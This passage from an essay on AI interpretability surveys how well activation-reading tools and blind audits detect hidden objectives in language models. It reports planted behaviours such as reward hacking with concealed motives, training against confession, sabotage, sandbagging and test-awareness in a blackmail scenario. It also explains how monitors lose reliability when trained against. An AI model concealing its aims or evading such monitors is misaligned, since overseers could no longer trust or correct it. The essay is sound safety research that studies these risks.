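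Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring activations, so they look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods. This is sensible, but they established the pattern using claims about the text, which anyone can check directly, unlike claims about the model's reasoning. An error that the verbaliser makes consistently would also recur.

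Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by having an AI judge reward true ones during a short final stage of training. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge could reward only claims it could verify from the text, so the improvement may not carry over to claims about the model's reasoning.

### Why accurate rebuilding does not make a description true

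Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can also identify something. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks who the man drinking a martini is. Everybody knows which man the question is about, even though his glass contains water.

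*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally and started another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, yet an AI judge rejected 99.3% of the second one's claims. Even the first became less truthful during training, as the share of its claims that the judge accepted fell from 21% to 7.6%.

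Part of the explanation may be that Claude's false descriptions still quoted the last word of each passage correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which covered the last word, explained 67% of the variance. The model and dataset were small, and the Opus 4.6 version's claims were much more accurate. But that version explained only 61% of the variance, less than the autoencoder that started from false descriptions.

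Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor itself to compare descriptions. It matched activations to their own descriptions over those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was the same description with one claim falsified, the original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points:

**(60.2 − 50) ÷ 6.7 ≈ 1.5 standard errors above chance**

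With only 35 comparisons, this could easily be luck. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original description was true, though it often may not have been.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. In their more realistic setting, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the features that were active most often, which is worrying for anyone looking for a rarely active motive.

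### Changing an activation to test a reading

A better check, based on Hacking's argument about microscopes, is to change the thing being observed and see whether the expected result follows. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This answer would have been very unlikely if the label were wrong.

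Natural language autoencoders allow a similar test. Researchers edit a description, rebuild one activation from the original and another from the edited version, and add the difference to the model's own activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, and about half the time the model's rhyme changed to match. But the edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made that word more likely.

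Their second experiment avoids this objection. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the activation probably did carry information about the reward. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to work on the public version.

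Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affected the choice but doubt that this makes it a belief. The state could be a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, and the same edit would change the answer in each case. To narrow this down, researchers would need edits that affect behaviour differently depending on which possibility is true.

### Random networks and random features

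A tool can also produce convincing readings when there is nothing to find. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly explain a network's decision. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods still produced almost the same highlights, so those methods could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

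Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They randomised the weights of language models of various sizes and trained an autoencoder on each. In many cases, descriptions of the resulting features predicted their activity about as well as for trained models. In a further control, the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, and the descriptions did little better than chance.

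The features probably reflected patterns in the text, which even a random network passes along. But Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represent more abstract ideas, while in random models they mostly kept responding to one word or a few. The usual scores did not show this difference. Earlier studies of very small language models and chess-playing models had also found clear differences between trained and random networks.

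Korznikov and colleagues left the model unchanged and instead started each feature in a random direction, letting training turn it by no more than about 37 degrees. These features scored 0.87 on the naming test, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They did just as well (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

Features can still learn a lot within the 37-degree limit, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and in a space that large, a feature at the limit can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training pushes it towards. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.) When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still high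 for random directions. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a feature's label unless it clearly works better than the same edit with random features.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in user prompts unlike the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better and used little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

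Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler probes on many datasets, including ones with little data or faulty labels, and the simpler probes performed better on average. Simpler methods could also expose flaws in datasets, which had seemed to be a strength of sparse autoencoders. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that they were misled at first by promising results, and that the advantages disappeared whenever they found a strong enough alternative.

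Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these were mostly tests of detecting something researchers had already labelled, which is what probes are for. Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out other uses, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and describes a new version. The case for them therefore depends on whether they help researchers discover things no one has labelled, and the record on that is mixed. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help in the audit of the chocolate-loving model, but auditors in an earlier version of the same audit succeeded with one trained on the model's own training data.

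In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of tool on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts the open model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function that produces random numbers. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed change of this kind, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

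The tools did affect the predictor's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. The predictors were much stronger than the models they studied, so they may already have worked out most of what they could have learned from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let them change activations, which would have been close to running the experiment itself.

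Bazzani and Mossing had a similar result when they tried to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Their improved autoencoder was no better at this than the original. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. That would be a serious problem for an instrument that reads motivations, because a model that cheats for a high score and one that cheats to gain power later may differ only in what they would do in other situations.

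## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

To test whether an auditor can uncover a model's hidden aims, researchers need a model whose hidden aims they already know, which they usually have to create. They train an ordinary model to have a particular tendency, check that it appears, train the model not to admit it, and then have investigators look for it without knowing what it is. LIGO's secret team tested its colleagues in much the same way.

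### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an earlier audit of the chocolate-loving model on which Anthropic later tested natural language autoencoders.

To make it, the researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents reporting that reward models had these flaws. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never admit why.

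The researchers used the other five flaws as a check. A model that had only picked up 47 rewarded habits would not be expected to exploit these five, but this one did. It also exploited new flaws that the researchers introduced only during testing. The only thing connecting all these behaviours was that the model had learned that reward models rate them highly. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that it was pursuing a high score, so its motive is known as well as its behaviour.

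Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Only two of the three teams with weights could use sparse autoencoders, according to a reader's notes on the study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

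The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. The decisive evidence was the small set of documents about reward models. A team that found these documents could read the list of flaws or ask the model about those flaws.

The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found that one of the features it activated led to the documents. Anthropic later found the documents equally well by putting the same sentence into an ordinary search engine for the training data, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. This weakened the initial impression that the researcher's method could read knowledge the model was hiding.

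A follow-up experiment gave better evidence for the white-box tool. Searching the training data for the model's chocolate omelette recipe turned up only other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about flaws in reward models, alongside those about cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This comes close to reading a motive from a single odd action, though the researchers already knew the motive.

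Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it. The results also depend on how well the model conceals its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B. Two black-box tricks had made the original model mention the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they almost never worked on the new one. One feature from a general-purpose sparse autoencoder became active wherever the new model exploited a flaw. However, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects in the unmodified Llama, and nobody ran a game to test whether an auditor would recognise its importance.

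### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, writing code that passes only the expected tests, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

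They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from demonstrations, 3,000 conversations in which an AI displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method, which showed it examples of not confessing, or a stricter one, which also penalised confessions. So:

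**14 behaviours × 2 ways of planting × 2 kinds of training against confession = 56 models**

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if an AI judge decided that any of them described the planted behaviour. Each tool's score comes from 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

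| Extra tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that starts with chosen words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They take the audited model out of its usual role, for example by making it write what a user might say next. The helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collects the results. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain depended on trying many variations of them.

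One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But when the audited model wrote users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training against confession.

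White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training. On these, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, against 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same milder training, the success rate was almost the same either way (34.4% and 33.5%). On models with the stricter training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. The best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the easiest models, but on the hardest ones no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

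The smaller differences may not mean much, because the 16 runs on each model are not independent and each group has only 14 models. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the easiest. One of those six had a planted scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator identified it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

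Black-box tools do not always have the advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game with models that deliberately did badly at tasks, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. The institute found probes and sparse autoencoders useful in the game, but also fragile and easily confused.

### Mistakes in the planting

In a March 2026 post about AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave slightly different figures, including about 37% for ordinary chat. The figures probably differ because of a mistake in the stricter training against confession. About 11% of the training examples taught the model to imitate a user's message instead of an AI's answer, so some models learned to end their answers with an invented user reply. The researchers found the error by checking the investigator's transcripts for behaviour they had not meant to plant.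 They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments.

A planted behaviour can also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that their main models showed each behaviour more often than a model without that training, which is an easier standard. If a model seldom shows its planted behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it is weaker evidence against the auditor's tools.

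### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They gave each tool's output to an AI judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the investigator barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text without a helper, it never did so. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

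Other tools distracted the investigator from methods that worked. Honesty steering changes a model's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The investigator pursued these false confessions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Summaries from Petri, an automated tester that mostly tries sabotage scenarios, had a similar effect. After reading them, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as usual and spent many of its questions on ideas unrelated to most of the planted behaviours, such as self-preservation.

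The investigator also sometimes had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant. One model had learned to write code that passed only the expected tests. A sparse autoencoder showed active features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

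A more capable investigator might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as AI agents improve. If so, AuditBench's scores partly measure Haiku 4.5 and may understate how much the white-box tools can help. But real auditors will not have a judge that knows the answer, so they need readings they can interpret without one.

### What the success rates leave out

Ten guesses per run is generous. If each successful run with the best tool contained one correct guess, then 100 runs would produce 58 correct guesses out of 1,000. Some guesses are also likely to succeed without any evidence. Suppose that an auditor submitted the same ten common faults for every model, and three of them happened to be among the 14 planted behaviours. The auditor would score:

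**3 ÷ 14 ≈ 21%**

That is about what honesty steering achieved. Every tool had the same ten guesses, so comparisons between tools are still informative, but a score of 58% does not mean that an auditor's main suspicion is right 58% of the time.

A more serious gap is that all 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure something like sensitivity and leave the false positive rate unknown. A sensitivity of 58% would give a likelihood ratio of 58 if auditors wrongly reported a planted behaviour in 1% of clean models, but only about 1.2 if they did so in half. The investigator has to submit guesses whatever it finds, so it would presumably report ten behaviours in a clean model too. Even if clean models were tested, false positives would be hard to count, because the original Llama model has quirks of its own, and a guess that doesn't match a planted behaviour may correctly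 describe one of them.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include clean models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two versions without that training. An automated agent, also built on Petri, produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

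The human was essential because the agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others, many showing milder misbehaviour. Even the clean models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor still saw some chance that it was a saboteur.

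Two correct acquittals say very little about false positives. The exact form of the 3/n bound gives:

**(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p ≈ 78%**

An auditor who wrongly accused three-quarters of clean models would still have about a 6% chance of clearing both clean models in this test. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this was an easier test of sensitivity than AuditBench.

Most AuditBench audits also require investigators only to describe what the model does, such as flattering users, and not to explain why. In Anthropic's original game, investigators had to find the common cause of many behaviours, which is closer to what an instrument for motivations would have to find.

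### Asking a model about a planted thought

Before they were trained not to confess, AuditBench models that had learned their planted behaviour from demonstrations described it on about 9% of test prompts, although they had seen no document about it. A model might therefore serve as an instrument for reading itself, but its descriptions could also be guesses or repeat what people write about AI.

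In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tested whether a model can detect and identify a concept placed in its activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction that represented the word. In a step called concept injection, Lindsey added this direction to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey had chosen the word, so the model's answer could be checked against it.

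At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. The 3/n bound puts the false positive rate below about 3%, so a correct report would have a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. Injecting concepts did not increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards saying yes does not explain the result. But when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

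Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion weights in *Latent Introspection* (2026). The table adds figures for the two largest models from Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), and for Gemma from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). For Qwen and Llama, each hit rate is the highest at any layer and excludes incoherent answers.

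| Model | Notices an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before its later training | about 40% | not given | 42.3% |

The last row shows why false alarms matter. That version of Gemma had a higher hit rate than the finished model, but it claimed to notice an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its reports carried no information.

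Detecting an injected concept seems to be largely separate from identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses the content. They also found that its yes answers were less specific than its lack of false alarms suggests. At one setting where it detected injections well, it also said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials with an injection.

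In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked what kind of anomaly a model notices. They began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept, and left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these trials as injected thoughts. Given a third option, that somebody had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

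The models' reports are therefore some evidence that something odd has happened, but poor evidence that it happened inside the network. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect, and they think developers could probably train models to make the distinction. But training can also make a model's reports about itself worse. In the March figures for AuditBench, the models that had learned their planted behaviours from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before they were trained against confessing, and on about 2% after the stricter version of that training.

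## Whether planted behaviours stand in for natural ones

Audits of planted behaviours test tools on models that somebody deliberately altered. Developers want to use the same tools on models whose bad habits, if any, arose by accident in ordinary training. Collins pointed out that calibrating with a test signal assumes the signal affects the instrument as the real thing would. Researchers have begun to check that assumption for AI models, and it holds less well than the auditing scores suggest.

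### Traces of narrow training

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. They usually make one by giving a finished model extra training on a single subject, such as documents full of false facts about baking cakes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this training leaves traces in the model's activations that are detectable even on unrelated text.

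They took 10,000 passages of unrelated text and ran them through the model as it was before the extra training and as it was afterwards. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they calculated:

**trace = average of (activation after training − activation before training)**

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and training changes them by (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 1) on three passages. The average change is (3, 0). Averaging leaves only the change common to all three passages, because the parts that vary with the passage cancel out.

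Minder and colleagues had the model convert the trace into likely words. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the 20 most likely words related to the training subject. They also added the trace to the model's activations while it wrote. When they did this to a model with false beliefs about cakes and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing instructions for baking a cake.

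They then asked an AI agent to work out what 33 such models had learned. With these readings and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the details right for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

This is useful for finding out what a model was trained on, but it is a problem for tests of auditing tools. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces in models broadly trained to chat. A tool might therefore pass a test on planted behaviours by detecting traces of the planting, much as microscopists saw mesosomes that their fixative had produced. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who recovered secret words by subtracting one model's activations from another's, may owe some of their success to such traces.

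The likely cause is that the training examples all share a subject, so a model predicts them better if it always represents that subject. When the researchers undid the change along the trace, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

Their remedy was to mix ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one web passage for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents could, on average, name no more than the broad subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model.

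### The same behaviour, trained differently

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted the same behaviours in models by seven methods and compared how easily tools could read them. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The study used 61 small models, with about a billion weights each.

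Some models learned from demonstrations or documents. Others learned from preferences, with the researchers showing a model pairs of answers and training it to favour one over the other. In the most realistic version, they reran the open model OLMo's original preference training with some of the data altered to fit the behaviour. They also made 96 models by distillation, training a fresh model to imitate the answers of one that already had the behaviour.

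A strong habit is easier to spot than a weak one, so they adjusted the training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The tools still gave very different results. These are averages for activation oracles:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How often an AI investigator identified it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, rerun of preference training | 10.8% |
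| Distilled from a model that learned from demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model that learned from documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model that learned from preferences in extra training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from a model with rerun preference training | 4.8% |

Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake models, so the gaps are probably not due to chance. But the ranking of the methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. The tools also generally needed the original model for comparison, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

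Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the behaviour became much harder to find in two, much easier in two, and stayed about the same in four. Part of the disagreement with Minder and colleagues may come from how the models were matched. Some of their mixed models had learned the false facts less well, and a weaker belief may leave a weaker trace.

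Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to read by damaging it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two of the cake models, which both showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens, a tool that turns activations into the words a model seems closest to writing, found more cake-related words in the first. Across 19 models from the same collection, the tool tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

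That correlation could have other causes, but Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 models that followed a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The logit lens improved most on those that recovered most of their general ability. The original versions had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor might think the model was hiding its reasons when it had just lost the tendency to give them. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* raises the same worry about models that show the intended behaviour but have become less coherent.

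Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to check that a model organism shows the behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise writes and computes much as the original did. They recommend training on preferences instead of demonstrations, not mixing in chat data arbitrarily, and moving the trained model part of the way back towards the original:

**merged weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × trained weight**

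If a weight was 0.4 before training and 0.8 afterwards, a q of 0.75 gives 0.7. A lower q repairs more of the damage but also removes more of the behaviour. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, which seems to conflict with the advice about chat data, but their experiments added web text to documents. Researchers can't rely on mixing without checking the result.

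None of this shows which models are realistic. Distilled models are harder to read, which makes them useful as difficult tests, but nobody knows how readable a naturally acquired bad habit would be. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, the organiser's account of a project that built a collection of deceptive models, concludes that those models were too simple for the results to carry over even to current leading models.

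### Behaviours that hardly appear

A test on a planted behaviour also depends on the behaviour being there, but only seven of the 13 smaller AuditBench models passed the check for this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The researchers had registered their criteria in advance, including a lead of clearly more than 20 percentage points over the original Qwen model. The models that failed included those meant to flatter users, go along with users' mistakes, promote themselves or subtly favour Russia.

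This makes an auditing score hard to interpret. Suppose that a tool leads auditors to 70% of the behaviours that clearly appear, and that they guess the others correctly 10% of the time. Over all 13 models, they would score:

**(7 ÷ 13) × 70% + (6 ÷ 13) × 10% ≈ 42%**

The score would then badly understate how well the tool works on behaviours that are present. It could also overstate how well the tool works. A white-box tool might pick up traces of the training in a model that hardly ever shows the behaviour, and the auditors would still get credit for finding it.

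A model that fails the check may still have the behaviour, since different prompts might have brought it out. Ordinary models also flatter people, which makes a 20-point gap harder to reach. AuditBench's main scores come from larger models that this check did not cover, so nobody can correct them by applying the same fraction. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting how often each model shows its behaviour alongside how often auditors find it.

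### Predicting how an ordinary model's answer will change

Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that needs no planted behaviour. Nobody knows for certain why an ordinary model does something odd, but anyone can edit the prompt and see whether the model still does it. A good explanation should help people predict the result, so the measured result can serve as the known answer for checking an explanation, even an incomplete one.

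They built the test in five steps:

1. They collected 30 answers from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. An AI investigator read the answers and picked out unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30% of the time.
3. The investigator edited the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and collected 30 new answers after each edit.
4. An AI judge checked whether these experiments supported the investigator's explanation.
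5. The researchers turned some of the edits into claims that a particular change would alter the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had moved by 15 or less.

In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy. False claims are hard to spot because they come from edits that the investigator thought were worth trying.

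As mentioned earlier, none of the three kinds of white-box tool helped an AI predictor on this test. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, across all the settings the researchers used, adding a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

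Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to audit because planting a behaviour adds something to the activations that does not belong there. An auditor looking for a model's secret word can check which concepts are active and pick one that appears nowhere in the conversation. When a phrase in the prompt causes an ordinary model's behaviour, everything else in the prompt is active too, and the auditor has to find out which part mattered.

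The researchers acknowledge an obvious weakness in the test. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result, so nobody needs a tool to predict it. White-box tools matter most where no clean edit exists, such as when deciding whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed what it did. Failure on the easier questions suggests that the tools will also fail on the harder ones, but does not prove it.

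Defenders could also say that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models. The models named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The descriptions may have given something away, because people who knew the answers wrote them, but the tool's suggestions do not seem to have been hard to think of.

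Training worked better than reading activations. Models trained on such claims became much better at predicting how edits would change their own answers, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training. However, one small model trained on the same claims about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the models were introspecting.

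A similar test could check a tool that reads motivations, using edits that separate a model's possible motives for cheating.

### Keeping some instruments out of training

Developers can train a model in ways that reward particular readings. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) warns that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target. Earlier instruments did not have this problem, since astronomers could not change Jupiter to get a different view through a telescope, and surveying the seafloor did not alter its magnetic stripes.

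The usual proposal is to keep some instruments out of training and use them only to check the finished model, as a teacher keeps exam questions from students. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on such instruments "The Most Forbidden Technique".

The odds formula shows what is at stake. Suppose that developers think a model is as likely to be bad as good, and that an instrument flags 80% of bad models and 10% of good ones. If it does not flag this model, the odds that the model is bad fall to:

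**1 × (20% ÷ 90%) ≈ 0.22, a probability of about 18%**

If, because of training, the instrument now flags only 10% of bad models, the ratio becomes 90% ÷ 90%, and the same clean reading leaves the probability at 50%. The developers might not notice, because the reading would look just as reassuring.

Developers can also make an instrument less reliable without training on it, by starting again whenever it flags a model. If every model is bad and each has an independent 20% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one passes in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Anyone judging the final result would need to know how many attempts came before it.

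Some researchers think a complete ban goes too far. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* argues that all training relies on imperfect measures of what developers want, and that experiments should determine whether activations are a worse measure than behaviour. Activations might even help developers train a model to act well for the right reasons. The essay also doubts that white-box tools are reliable enough yet to be worth reserving as a final check. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* takes the middle position that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve.

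An instrument may become less reliable even if developers never train against it. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports early experiments on one small model in which this happened to some monitors. Developers would therefore have to retest a held-out instrument on known cases after training, and most of the known cases they have are planted.

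## Readings of deployed models and the dispute over their authority

Developers have already used white-box tools on real models, without waiting for better test cases in which the answer is known. Anthropic read Claude Opus 4.6's activations in an audit before releasing it, and read other models' activations after those models broke into real computer systems during tests. Both times, researchers wanted to know what a model had believed. They had no record of the true answer, so they could only check whether the readings agreed with other evidence.

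### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But when they applied a natural language autoencoder, the tool that writes descriptions of activations, one description included the words "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

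To find out how common this was, they took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the tool describe the activation at each one, and asked an AI grader whether the description referred to a test. A single yes was enough to count the whole transcript as test-aware. This makes small grading errors important. If the grader wrongly said yes to 1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, the share of innocent transcripts it flagged would be:

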